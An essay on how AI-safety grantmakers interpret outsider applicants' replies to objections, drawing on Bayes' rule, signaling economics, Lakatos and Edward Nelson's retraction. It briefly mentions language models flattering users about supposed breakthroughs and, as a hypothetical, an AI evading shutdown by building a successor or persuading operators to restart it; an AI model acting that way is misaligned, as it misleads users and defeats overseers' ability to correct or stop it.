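# How applicants respond to criticism, and what it shows about unconventional research proposals

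## Outsider proposals and why funders look at replies to objections

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of the independent work in the field depends on grants from philanthropists. Some applicants have published nothing in the field and know nobody who could vouch for them. Others have credentials but start from ideas that most alignment researchers do not share. A request for research money from either is an *outsider proposal*.

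A grantmaker considering an outsider's proposal cannot rely on the applicant's reputation, and often has neither the time nor the background to judge whether the argument is right. But raising an objection and seeing how the applicant responds takes little effort. An applicant who accepts the point and repairs the theory looks like a better bet than one who accuses the reviewer of bad faith. It is less clear whether that impression is accurate and how much funding should depend on it.

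### Why a conceptual proposal offers nothing to check early

Some outsider proposals include an experiment, which makes them comparatively easy to handle. Suppose an applicant wants to detect harmful behavior in a language model by training probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input. A grantmaker can fund one month of work, check how many planted cases of harmful behavior the probes caught, and stop funding the project if they caught none.

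A *conceptual proposal* is a plan to produce an argument, a definition or a theory, and no early experiment could show it failing. Suppose an applicant asks for $40,000 to spend six months on a definition of corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets its operators correct it or switch it off. She hopes to prove that no system meeting her definition would resist shutdown. After one month she has some pages of definitions. A mathematician could check the proof once she has written it, but a valid proof wouldn't show whether the definition fits any system that a company might build. The grantmaker can judge that only from her arguments and other people's.

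Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, three of which were marked as having a high bar. One was conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, which Open Philanthropy described as extremely hard to reason about well. Another was entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy advised applicants who had a choice of topics to pick something else. Yet it wanted new approaches because it saw a serious possibility that no current one would work for superintelligent systems. It also admitted that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew. So an outsider with a new theory was proposing work that the funder thought might be needed but was probably least able to evaluate.

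### The funders, and how an objection reaches an applicant

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is by far the largest funder in the field. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, puts the funder's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and expects $1 billion in 2026. Most of these grants start from the staff's own research rather than an application, which makes them hard for outsiders to get. The 2025 call was an exception. Applicants sent a 300-word expression of interest and could expect an answer within two weeks. Some were asked to revise and resubmit, and others were invited to send a full proposal. For small grants, a short video call usually completed the process. For larger ones, Open Philanthropy wanted to discuss its biggest concerns further. Applicants could therefore respond to objections before the decision,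 either in writing at the start or in conversation near the end. The call closed to new applicants in April 2025, and the funder may work differently now.

The person raising the objection may also be fairly new to the job. MATS trains alignment researchers, and its advertisement *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* offers fellows places on that team as junior grantmakers, who would co-lead grant investigations.

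For most of the past decade, an unknown applicant would more naturally have tried the Long-Term Future Fund, a small fund under the Centre for Effective Altruism. From 2017 onwards it made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000. It closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, written by one of its outgoing managers, gives several reasons, including that the managers had other work they thought more valuable and that the unusual grants they liked best created legal trouble for the parent organisation. The manager also writes that grantmakers rarely understand an area deeply without many years in it, which makes it hard for them to build conviction about promising ideas that are overlooked or "low status". If that is right, it explains much of the interest in how applicants behave, because grantmakers who cannot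 confidently judge a theory will look for something else to judge.

Two successors have taken over the fund's money and applicants. About a quarter of the remaining balance, $0.9 million, went to seed the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and accepts applications at any time. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000 and individuals can apply. EA Funds has promised quarterly public reports, starting before the end of 2026, with sample write-ups of what the fund supported and why. Later applicants may learn something from these write-ups, but the write-ups don't give anyone an objection to answer.

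The other three quarters, about $2.8 million, goes to existing applicants and to longtermist projects, chiefly through a new platform that Habryka (2026) describes in *Lightcone Commons*. Its organisers expected $15–25 million to pass through the first round, with recommendations due around 23 October 2026. Donors on the platform choose which evaluators to trust, and evaluators rank the projects. Evaluators can comment on each other's write-ups and debate them. Donors can read these exchanges, but applicants can't, because even the widest visibility setting for a write-up excludes them. Applicants may still hear of an objection if donors who fund projects directly ask them about it, and they can edit their applications at any time after submitting. But an applicant who could have answered an objection well may never learn that an evaluator raised it.

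Applicants elsewhere also commonly receive no feedback. In *hamp's Shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, hamp complained of being turned down for a grant without feedback and then being asked to rate the experience. A part-time worker at EA Funds replied with a link to notes on why grantmakers do not usually give feedback.

Manifund, the most open of the channels, is a website where anyone can post a proposal and ask for money. Some of the money comes from *regrantors*, people who are given a budget by Manifund to spend as they judge best. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and the organisation was raising between $2 million and $5 million for another round. Regrantors comment under a proposal, where the applicant can answer and later donors can read the exchange. These exchanges can affect funding decisions. Manifund's *Why self-fund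 your regranting* recounts that when the research group Timaeus posted its first proposal, Evan Hubinger funded it and two other regrantors added to the grant because he had. An unanswered objection is just as visible as an endorsement like his. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* adds that regrantors can give feedback and mentoring that programme officers with hundreds of grants are often too busy to provide. Manifund has an interest in saying so, though hamp's experience suggests the same.

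The remaining channel is public forums, mainly LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where authors post theories and anyone may object. A grantmaker can read old threads there without having taken part. Rejected applicants often receive no objection to answer, so private replies come mostly from people who got some way through the process, while public replies come from people who chose to argue there. A grantmaker who compares an applicant with "how applicants usually respond" is therefore comparing them with a selected group.

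### Four responses, and the word "crank"

A reviewer of the corrigibility proposal discussed earlier points out that a system could meet the applicant's definition and accept shutdown, but still have built a second system that carries on in its place.

*Updating* is changing the claim, its scope or one's stated confidence because of an objection. The applicant updates if she restricts her theorem to systems that cannot build other systems. *Defending* is keeping the claim and giving reasons that address the objection. She defends if she shows that her definition already counts a successor's actions as the original system's own. Her reasons need not be correct, but they must address successors. *Ignoring* is not replying to an objection one knows of, or replying without addressing it. She ignores the objection if she responds with three paragraphs on how urgent alignment is. *Escalating* is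 moving from the objection to the critic's motives or standing, or to public or personal pressure. She escalates if she posts that the reviewer is protecting his own grants.

These terms describe actions, and one e-mail can contain several. An applicant may give up a lemma, defend the main theorem and end with an insult.

A *crank* is someone who holds a belief that experts reject and whom no counter-evidence will persuade. A grantmaker might call an applicant a crank after sending the same counterexample three times and receiving the same theorem back each time. People have drawn up checklists for spotting cranks, but calling someone a crank is always a judgement. It is difficult to establish that no evidence would change a person's mind, because three failed attempts do not rule out that another would succeed.

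### Theories developed with language models

The issue has become more pressing since 2025 because a person with no training in a field can now discuss a theory with a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and produce a long, fluent document full of technical vocabulary. Reviewers used to be able to set some proposals aside quickly because of clumsy prose or missing notation, but these flaws are now much less common in bad work.

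*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), posted on LessWrong in September 2025, lists signs that a model has misled someone about a supposed breakthrough. They include a model confirming the breakthrough in a long conversation or with its memory feature switched on, an author with no peer-reviewed work in the area, and a theory that combines several fields and relies on words like "recursive", "emergent" and "quantum". The model may also have told the author that their own doubts show the idea is valid. Someone who believes this can treat any objection as support for the idea.

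eggsyntax recommends two checks before an author shares the idea publicly. For the first and quicker one, the author takes a leading model that has never discussed the idea, turns off memory and personalisation, and decides in advance how much weight its verdict will get. The author then attaches the work and asks for a critical analysis of whether it is valid, whether it is new and whether the mathematics is right, with probabilities for rival views of the project. The prompt does not reveal whose work it is, since models often flatter a person who presents work as their own. If the verdict is bad, the author will want to show it to the original model, and eggsyntax warns against this because that model will probably explain the criticism away. An applicant who does it anyway arrives at a funder with a prepared answer to every objection, and the model may have written the answers too.

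The next check takes more work, and eggsyntax considers it more important. The author states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designs an experiment that could refute it, publicly registers the prediction and then runs the experiment. An author whose idea survives both checks should write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the evidence and politely ask other people for feedback.

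A commenter, Charlie Steiner, called the part about experiments the weakest in the essay. He argued that scientists do plenty of work without a hypothesis or an experiment, and that it would be better to ask whether the author knows the state of the art and has done the work to make the idea usable by others. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the stricter advice, arguing that readers who had been fooled would apply any exemption to themselves. In the terms above, this reply mostly defends but also concedes something. Both have a point, but Steiner's matters more for conceptual proposals. eggsyntax already exempts pure mathematics from the experimental check and says that its authors need feedback from some other source. An applicant with a new definition of corrigibility is in a similar position. Without an experiment, the applicant has only a model's opinion and other people's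 reactions to go on, so funders look at how the applicant responds to those reactions.

The number of such proposals is harder to establish. eggsyntax writes of "an unprecedented number of claimed breakthroughs" but gives no counts. Recipients have started screening for them, which is better evidence that there are many, though it doesn't give a rate. By the time of the post, LessWrong's moderators had a standard reason for rejecting submissions that looked like the product of a flattering model, and another for text that a model had largely written. In 2026 every application on Lightcone Commons carries a score from Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. A detector can't separate good theories from bad ones, however. eggsyntax insists that a model's involvement is no reason by itself to dismiss an idea, and that seems right, more so as the models improve.

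Evaluators have little time for each application. Habryka speaks of soliciting thousands of applications and tells new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work up front. An evaluator who tried to read 1,000 applications in 50 hours would have three minutes for each. Staff rate the applications first, and Habryka does not ask evaluators to read them all, but evaluators still do not have time to work through an unfamiliar theory of agency. They can, however, read a reply to a pointed objection in a few minutes.

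### Three separate questions

A reply can be quick to read without being informative. The first question is whether people with good theories answer objections differently from people with bad ones, and how large the difference is. The second is whether evaluators read replies well. A tired grantmaker might miss a real difference between applicants and respond instead to fluency or good manners. The third is how much weight a reply should get in the decision. Even if evaluators read replies accurately, replies might deserve little weight if an hour spent on the argument itself would tell evaluators more, or if relying on replies would mean rejecting too many stubborn people who happen to be right.

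## What a reply to an objection can be evidence of

A grantmaker reading a reply may want to learn whether the idea is right, whether the applicant will do good research, or how much time and trouble dealing with the applicant will take. The same reply can be encouraging on one of these questions and discouraging on another.

Suppose the corrigibility applicant replies the next day that the reviewer's objection about successor systems is fatal, that she can't repair the theorem and that she is withdrawing her application. Her idea is almost certainly wrong as it stands, but a funder may well want to hear again from someone who can see that in a day and say so. Suppose instead she replies that Definition 3 already covers successors and that she is sick of amateurs handing out the money. If Definition 3 does cover them, the objection fails, but the funder has also learned that managing this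 grant will be unpleasant. Or suppose she thanks the reviewer, accepts the objection, then accepts two more that contradict it, and rewrites the proposal each time. She would be very easy to work with but would probably get nowhere, because she can't tell which objections deserve a rewrite.

Funders may care more about the person than about the idea. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (Linch, 2022) draws on about four months of part-time work, mainly for the Long-Term Future Fund. Linch writes that when grantmakers seriously consider a project and then reject it, the reason is usually the applicant's competence or fit with the project, though sometimes the fund has vetted the person badly. This makes some sense for a conceptual proposal. The corrigibility applicant wants six months to write a proof that doesn't exist yet, and even a perfect judgement of her draft wouldn't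 show whether she can finish the proof.

The time it takes to work with an applicant matters too, because grantmakers have so little of it. Linch thinks an extra hour is often not worth spending even when it would improve a decision about thousands of dollars. By that standard, ten extra hours of correspondence with an applicant count noticeably against a $40,000 grant, whether or not her theorem is true.

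### From the reply to the idea

A reviewer who judges an idea by the applicant's conduct has to infer first how competent the applicant is, and then from that whether the idea is true. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophy paper on how laypeople can choose between experts who disagree, describes how this might work. A listener who can verify an expert's premises and see that they support the conclusion has what Goldman calls direct justification for believing it. A listener who can't do this may still notice that one debater rebuts every point while her opponent never rebuts anything. The listener can infer that she probably knows more about the subject and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect justification, and considers it reasonable but inconclusive.

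A reviewer of an outsider proposal has little to go on besides the applicant's replies to objections. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. An unknown applicant with a new theory has no track record in the field, few relevant credentials and probably nobody who agrees yet. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012) gives a more optimistic account of what ordinary citizens can judge, but it relies on their recognising a consensus among trustworthy experts, which doesn't exist when the experts have never read the theory.

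The inference is also weaker in grant review than in Goldman's debate. Both of his debaters claim expertise, so if only one of them always has an answer, that is some evidence in that debater's favor. An applicant has often spent months on her theory, while the grantmaker may have spent an hour on it. She ought to have an answer to most of the objections the grantmaker can think of, even if the theory is wrong.

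### How far a reply should move the estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. In the form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* presents, applied to replies, the rule is:

odds after the reply = odds before the reply × likelihood ratio

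The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the response is if the proposal is sound than if it is unsound. A proposal is *sound* if its central idea would survive full expert examination, so the ratio concerns only the idea, not the applicant's promise or manners.

The following numbers are invented. A funder receives 1,000 outsider proposals, of which 50 are sound, and raises one good objection to each. The funder classifies each applicant by their main response.

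| Main response | Sound proposals (of 50) | Unsound proposals (of 950) | Likelihood ratio | Share of this group that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | 20 (40%) | 190 (20%) | 2 | 9.5% |
| Defending | 20 (40%) | 285 (30%) | 1.33 | 6.6% |
| Ignoring | 6 (12%) | 190 (20%) | 0.6 | 3.1% |
| Escalating | 4 (8%) | 285 (30%) | 0.27 | 1.4% |

The ratio for updating is 40% divided by 20%, or 2. This raises the odds that a proposal is sound from 1:19 to 2:19, or 2 chances in 21 (9.5%). Counting applicants gives the same answer, since 210 update and 20 of those have sound proposals.

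So even when an applicant responds in the best way, the proposal is wrong nine times in ten. The reply nearly doubles the chance that the idea is sound, but the odds started at only 1 to 19, and reaching even odds would take a likelihood ratio of 19. If all 50 applicants with sound proposals had updated, the ratio would still have been only 5, and 21% of the updating group would have had sound proposals, because 190 applicants with unsound proposals updated too. Five updates in a row, each with a ratio of 2, would be enough if they were independent. But the same person would have written all five, and someone who concedes gracefully once will probably do it again whether or not the theory is sound.

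It is easy to confuse the 40% in the table with the 9.5%. The 40% is the share of sound proposals whose authors update, and the 9.5% is the share of updating authors whose proposals are sound. A grantmaker who remembers that good researchers often concede points is thinking of the 40%, but the 9.5% is the relevant figure for the decision. The terminology adds to the confusion, since statisticians call the first kind of figure a "likelihood", a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* describes as unfortunate.

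Replies are more useful for ranking proposals than for establishing that any of them is sound. In the example, an updating applicant's proposal is about seven times as likely to be sound as an escalating applicant's. Replies also change the reviewer's estimate most when the reviewer starts out undecided. If half of all proposals were sound, the same ratios would give an updating applicant's proposal a 67% chance of being sound and an escalating applicant's a 21% chance.

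A proposal that is probably unsound may still be worth funding. If a grant costs $40,000 and an unsound proposal is worth nothing, funding the updating group breaks even when a sound proposal is worth $420,000, and funding the escalating group breaks even at about $2.9 million. Neither value is absurd for a theory that might help to align very powerful systems, and Linch thinks the best grants are far more valuable than marginal ones. Any funding rule based on replies also has to account for the 30 of the 50 sound proposals that came from people who did not update.

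### Good and bad objections

The funder in the example raised only good objections, but a real reviewer in a hurry may misread a definition or raise a point that the applicant has already addressed. An applicant who understands her theory should then keep her claim and explain the mistake. If she concedes, she may not understand the theory well.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when an objection rests on a misreading, 10% of applicants with sound proposals update and 80% defend, while 30% of those with unsound proposals update and 40% defend. Updating now has a likelihood ratio of one third and lowers the chance that the proposal is sound from 5% to 1.7%. Defending has a ratio of 2 and raises it to 9.5%. If half of the funder's objections rest on misreadings and nobody can tell which half, 25% of applicants update overall whether or not their proposals are sound, so the funder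 learns nothing from an update.

Applicants also have a reason to concede to bad objections, because the person raising them controls the money. Linch warns that people may change their plans too much and too fast after quick feedback from a grantmaker, just because it comes from a source of funding. More generally, the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* suggests that taking ideas seriously is safe only for very clever people, because clever talkers will lead anyone else who does so into terrible conclusions. Even the smartest people its author knows don't accept certain arguments, such as the argument that we live in a simulation, though the author has never heard a coherent case against them. An applicant who can't answer an objection on the spot but keeps her theory may be showing the same good sense.

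Sometimes the two sides don't agree on what the objection was. In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an applicant described an hour of questions such as whether all policy work was a waste of time. Habryka, the fund manager who had asked them, called this a strawman. He said he had asked how the applicant expected to overcome obstacles that many people in policy report, and that he is usually uninterested in funding a project without compelling answers. He said he often asks alignment researchers a similar question, which is why they expect to make progress when the field has found little traction. The applicant later edited the post to acknowledge this.

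An applicant who hears the objection as "isn't all policy work a waste of time?" may reply with a good defence of policy work in general. A reviewer who believes he asked about specific obstacles will think that reply misses the point. Under the definitions used here, it would count as ignoring the objection, even though the applicant was trying to answer it. Habryka's question to alignment researchers has a further limitation, because it applies to nearly every proposal in the field. A good answer shows that the applicant has thought about why alignment is hard, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular definition of corrigibility is right.

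A colleague who assigned applications to evaluators called this kind of questioning fairly specific to Habryka and thought it could put off potential allies. The colleague had matched Habryka with this applicant partly because people more embedded in the community tend to be more open to frank discussion. If so, an outsider may react badly to hard questions only because they aren't used to how the community talks, and a reviewer would learn less from their reply than from the same reply by an insider.

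### When the reviewer can check the argument

Reviewers have reason to watch how applicants reply to criticism when they can't judge the theory itself, and the replies matter less as reviewers become better able to judge it. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) illustrates the principle with two pairs of speakers. In the first pair, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks without explaining it, and the listener believes the geologist. In the second, two people make surprising claims about physics, one with a detailed explanation and references, the other with an unconvincing argument that takes several leaps of faith, so the listener can compare their arguments. Yudkowsky concludes that someone who fully knows the arguments has very little left to learn from the speaker's authority.

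The general term for this is *screening off*. An argument's merit screens off its author's behaviour if a reviewer who knows the merit can learn nothing more about it from the behaviour. A reviewer who can follow the mathematics can read Definition 3 and see whether it covers successors. The tone of the applicant's reply is then irrelevant to that question. If her reply contains a new argument, the reviewer can check that too.

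Most checks are partial. Suppose a mathematician spends an afternoon on each of the 1,000 invented proposals and passes 45 of the 50 sound ones and 95 of the 950 unsound ones. A proposal that passes has a 32% chance of being sound, far higher than after any reply alone. Replies may also be less informative within this group, because the unsound proposals that passed probably came from more careful people, and careful people concede good points. If 34 of the 95 applicants with unsound proposals update, and 18 of the 45 with sound ones do, the likelihood ratio for updating drops from 2 to about 1.1, and an update raises the chance from 32% to only 35%.

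Checking every proposal this way would take one person about four years of working afternoons, so a funder could do it only for a shortlist. Once a reviewer has verified every line of the draft, the applicant's behaviour is no longer further evidence about the idea. But her replies are still evidence of whether she would notice a mistake in a proof she hasn't written yet, and of what she would be like to deal with for six months. Most of the work in a conceptual proposal is still to be done, so her behaviour remains relevant to the grant however thoroughly the existing text is checked.

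### Counting one judgement twice

Suppose a reviewer thinks a theory is wrong and raises an objection, and the applicant replies with a page of reasons for keeping the theory. The reviewer isn't convinced, so he writes "can't take criticism" in his notes and marks the proposal down again. But his only evidence of rigidity is his opinion that a reasonable person would have given up by now, and he had already counted that opinion against the proposal.

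The table shows how much this can matter. Suppose his doubts about the argument deserve a likelihood ratio of one third, which takes the proposal from 5% to 1.7%, and that the reply is independent of those doubts. If the page of reasons does address his objection, it is a defence, and the ratio of 1.33 raises the chance to 2.3%. If he decides that no reasons for a wrong theory could count as addressing the objection, he will class the reply as ignoring it. His opinion of the theory then turns slight evidence for it into evidence against it, and the ratio of 0.6 lowers the chance to 1.0%.

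Scientists use their own opinions about a subject to judge how far to trust a colleague. Goldman, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, calls this direct calibration. It is a fair way to decide whether to trust the colleague on some other question. But a scientist who distrusts a colleague because of one disagreement can't use that distrust as new evidence about the same disagreement. A reviewer can guard against this mistake by writing down, before the reply arrives, what an adequate answer would have to address.

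The mistake can also spread between reviewers. Goldman observes that a rumour presumably becomes no more credible when more people repeat it, if they all accepted it uncritically. On Lightcone Commons, one evaluator might call an applicant rigid, and three others might repeat this without checking it. A donor who read all four comments would have only the first evaluator's judgement. If that evaluator called the applicant rigid because they disliked the theory, the donor would have learned nothing about how the applicant handles criticism.

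### When applicants know that replies count

The discussion so far has assumed that applicants answer as they naturally would. But once they know that funders reward updating, people with unsound theories have a reason to update too. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is the standard economic treatment of this problem. In its model, employers can't see how productive a worker will be, but they can see how much education the worker has. Education can signal productivity even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that it is harder for less productive workers to acquire. Anyone could get hired more easily by studying longer, but only the more productive workers find it worth the effort.

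The same logic applies to a repaired theorem. Suppose a convincing repair raises an applicant's chance of a $40,000 grant by ten percentage points, which makes it worth $4,000 to her. If her theory is sound, the repair takes 20 hours, which costs her $1,000 at $50 an hour. If the theory is unsound, finding something that looks like a repair takes 100 hours and costs $5,000. Only applicants with sound theories will bother, so a repair is good evidence that the theory is sound. If a language model can produce a plausible repair in an hour for either kind of theory, everyone will send one, and a repair will no longer help distinguish sound theories from unsound ones. A promise to narrow the claim was never strong evidence, because anyone can write one in a minute.

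Once the test is well known, funders should expect to learn more from bad behaviour than from good. In the invented example, a little gaming would make updating useless as a signal. Of the 950 applicants with unsound proposals, 760 do not update. If a quarter of these learn to, drawn evenly from the other three groups, the number who update rises from 190 to 380. That is 40%, the same rate as among the sound proposals, so an update leaves the chance that a proposal is sound at 5%. Escalating remains a bad sign, because most of the people who escalated before still do, and the share of sound proposals among those who escalate rises only from 1.4% to 1.8%.

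Reviewers who can check a repair are harder to fool. *Signaling to Experts* extends Spence's model to employers who differ in how well they can assess workers directly, and funders differ in the same way. A repair that only looks right will help an applicant if the reviewer is a generalist, but a logician may notice the flaw. Goldman has a similar worry that quick, smooth answers in a debate may suggest an expert has mastered the subject, when skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people will pay a lot for a convincing one.

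There is good evidence that language models have weakened a similar signal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for small projects, usually for between $30 and $250. Before language models came into wide use, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Tailoring predicted effort, which in turn predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Once the models were in wide use, tailoring no longer predicted completion, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market without such signals, the ablest fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

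Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same site to study a tool, launched in April 2023, that wrote cover letters. After the launch, the correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which letters those were. An applicant who writes a careful reply unaided may likewise get less credit for it.

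A cover letter is easier to automate than an answer to an unexpected objection, particularly on a live call, so replies to objections may have lost less of their value. Both studies also cover small freelance jobs rather than research grants. More worryingly for outsiders, Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between employers' callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which reflect past work on the site, then rose by 22%. They suggest that this may favour established workers over newcomers. If grantmakers stop trusting replies and turn to track records, applicants without one will lose the most.

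## Updating: concessions, repairs and withdrawals

A reviewer can check whether an applicant has updated, rather than only acknowledged a criticism, by comparing the old and new versions of her proposal. If she has updated, she will have dropped or weakened a claim, or added a new one.

The corrigibility applicant could update in several ways after the objection about successor systems. She could *repair* the theory by adding a commitment, for example that a system counts as accepting shutdown only if nothing it has set in motion goes on pursuing its goals. This also rules out a system that leaves instructions for a human assistant, a case the reviewer never mentioned, and she may no longer be able to prove her theorem. She could *narrow* the claim to systems that cannot build other systems. That is an honest change, but almost any AI system with access to a computer can start another program,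 so the theorem may no longer apply to anything a company would want to build. Or she could *withdraw* the claim.

Two other replies resemble these. In a *verbal concession*, the applicant calls successors a crucial consideration and promises to discuss them in future work, but leaves the theorem as it was. Under the definitions used here, this counts as ignoring the objection. *Giving in to pressure* is harder to spot because the text does change. She rewrites the theorem because the reviewer controls the money, and she would have rewritten it the other way for a reviewer with the opposite view. One way to check whether she is giving in is to ask her, preferably on a call, what else in the proposal the objection affects. She can probably work that out if she has understood the objection, but if she is only complying, she has little to go on except the reviewer's own words.

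### Lakatos's test of a repair

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed the best-known test of a repair around 1970. He observed that scientists rarely drop a theory when a prediction fails. They keep its central claims, which he called the hard core, and change one of the assumptions around them. Lakatos thought this was often reasonable, and his test for when it is has two steps. The first is to check whether the changed theory predicts anything new, beyond the failure that prompted the change, and the second is to check whether any of the new predictions comes true. He called a series of changes *progressive* if it passes both steps, and *degenerating* if each change only accounts for the latest failure.

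When the orbits of Uranus and Mercury didn't match Newton's theory, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that unseen planets were pulling on them. Uranus was straying from its predicted path by the 1840s, and Le Verrier calculated where to look for the planet responsible. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot. In 1859 he proposed a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury to explain a drift in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the drift with a new theory of gravity. Both repairs passed the first step as soon as Le Verrier proposed them, but only the Neptune repair passed the second.

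For conceptual proposals, which don't predict planets, Lakatos's earlier study of mathematics, *Proofs and Refutations*, offers a closer comparison. His example was Euler's formula, which says that in a solid with flat faces, corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside has twice as many of each, which gives 4. A defender of the formula can declare that the hollow cube was never a proper solid, or can limit the formula to solids without dents or holes, where it holds. Lakatos preferred to find the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube and make it a condition of the theorem. Mathematicians then learn why the formula holds and which other solids will obey it.

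The reviewer could test the corrigibility applicant's repair in the same way, by trying her new definition on a case that neither of them had in mind, such as a system that talks an operator into switching it back on. If the definition gives a sensible answer, the repair does more than she designed it to do. Her theory is degenerating if she needs a new clause for this case and another for the next one.

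Reviewers can apply the first step of Lakatos's test without hindsight, although the usual objection is that the whole test requires it. They can see at once whether the new version of a theory commits the applicant to anything beyond the case that broke the old one. That is enough to catch a mere patch but not to identify a correct theory, since the missing planet near Mercury would have passed too. The second step does need hindsight, because a funder can't know in advance whether the new version's predictions will be confirmed. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating theory can recover, and he set no deadline for giving one up. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend replied that a standard with no deadline offers no guidance about what to do now, and he was right about the second step. Lakatos nevertheless thought that research foundations should refuse money to degenerating programmes, so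 he evidently expected them to recognise one in time.

### Edward Nelson's proof that arithmetic is inconsistent

In September 2011 Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, announced that he was writing up a proof that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is inconsistent. If the axioms were inconsistent, mathematicians could derive a contradiction from them, and from that any statement. Baez (2011), in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic*, bet that Nelson had made a mistake, and noted that almost no mathematicians believed the conclusion. Baez also pointed to Nelson's good work in quantum field theory, and admitted to probably taking him more seriously than "some random unknown guy" because they had the same thesis adviser. An unknown author with the same outline might not have received the careful reading that followed.

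Nelson's argument used the Kolmogorov complexity of a number x, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Chaitin's theorem states that for any consistent theory T of this kind there is a limit ℓ such that T cannot prove K(x) > ℓ for any particular x, although K(x) is greater than ℓ for nearly all numbers. The proof uses a program that searches the proofs in T until it finds one showing that K(x) > ℓ for some x, and then prints x. If the program is shorter than ℓ, then K(x) < ℓ, so T is inconsistent. This proof works only if ℓ is larger than the length of a program that can check proofs in T.

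The mathematicians Kritchman and Raz had recently used this theorem to give a new proof of Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. They took the first 2^(ℓ+1) + 1 numbers and asked how many have complexity above ℓ. At least one must, because there are too few short programs to print them all. If there were exactly one, someone could run every short program until all the other numbers had been printed, and T could then prove that the remaining one has complexity above ℓ. Chaitin's theorem rules this out, so there must be at least two. The same reasoning rules out exactly two, then exactly three, and so on, until the count would have to exceed 2^(ℓ+1) + 1, which is impossible. If T could prove its own consistency, it could prove every step of this argument and therefore prove a contradiction.

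Nelson wanted to reach the contradiction without using a theory that proves its own consistency. In the mathematician Terence Tao's reconstruction, Nelson used a series of restricted theories, each able to prove the consistency of the one before, and took one step of the count in each theory. Baez reposted Tao's first objection less than two hours after publishing the blog post. Each theory needs its own proof checker, which must contain a description of that theory's restriction. There are more than 2^(ℓ+1) theories, so some of these descriptions must be longer than ℓ bits. If ℓ were 10, for example, there would be over 2,048 theories but only 2,047 strings of ten bits or fewer. For some theories, then, the limit in Chaitin's theorem is higher than ℓ, and the contradiction doesn't follow. Tao thought Nelson had assumed that a limit that works for a theory must also work for every restricted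 part of it.

Nelson at first defended his claim, replying on 28 September that the "complexity of a theory" was undefined, that Chaitin's theorem did not use it, and that he was working in a single fixed theory. Tao wrote a long answer, offering to clarify "one last time". About an hour later Nelson accepted the first part, denied using the step Tao was attacking, and promised a more detailed outline. The next morning Tao explained that the search program could work in only two ways. If it accepted any proof, it might find one that broke the restriction, which would not show a contradiction in the restricted theory. If it accepted only restricted proofs, it would be too long for the argument. Daniel Tausk, who had found the same error independently, also explained it to Nelson by e-mail. On 1 October Nelson told Tao, "You are quite right, and my original response was wrong", and withdrew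 the claim.

Nelson (2011) also posted a retraction, *inconsistency of P*, to the mailing list where he had announced the proof. In it he called the error irreparable, thanked both critics and explained that the program might find a shorter proof of high complexity, "with no control over how high". He described the problem in his own words, which is good evidence that he had understood Tao's objection and wasn't just giving in to a famous critic.

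Nelson withdrew his claim four days after Tao's first objection, which showed that he could recognise a fatal error in a project he had worked on for 25 years and admit it publicly. But a reviewer who stopped reading on the evening of 28 September would have seen only two confident rebuttals from someone whose conclusion almost no mathematician believed. Tao explained the error four times before Nelson agreed, and few applicants for a $40,000 grant will find a critic as able and patient as Tao.

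Nelson's conduct may also have been fairly normal for his field. One commenter in *another oops moment*, a LessWrong discussion of the episode, said that every retraction in mathematics they could think of had been cordial. This is one person's memory, and it leaves out mathematicians who should have retracted and didn't. Still, mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof has a gap. An applicant with a poor definition of corrigibility may never face an objection as conclusive as Tao's, so she can more easily keep defending her definition in good faith.

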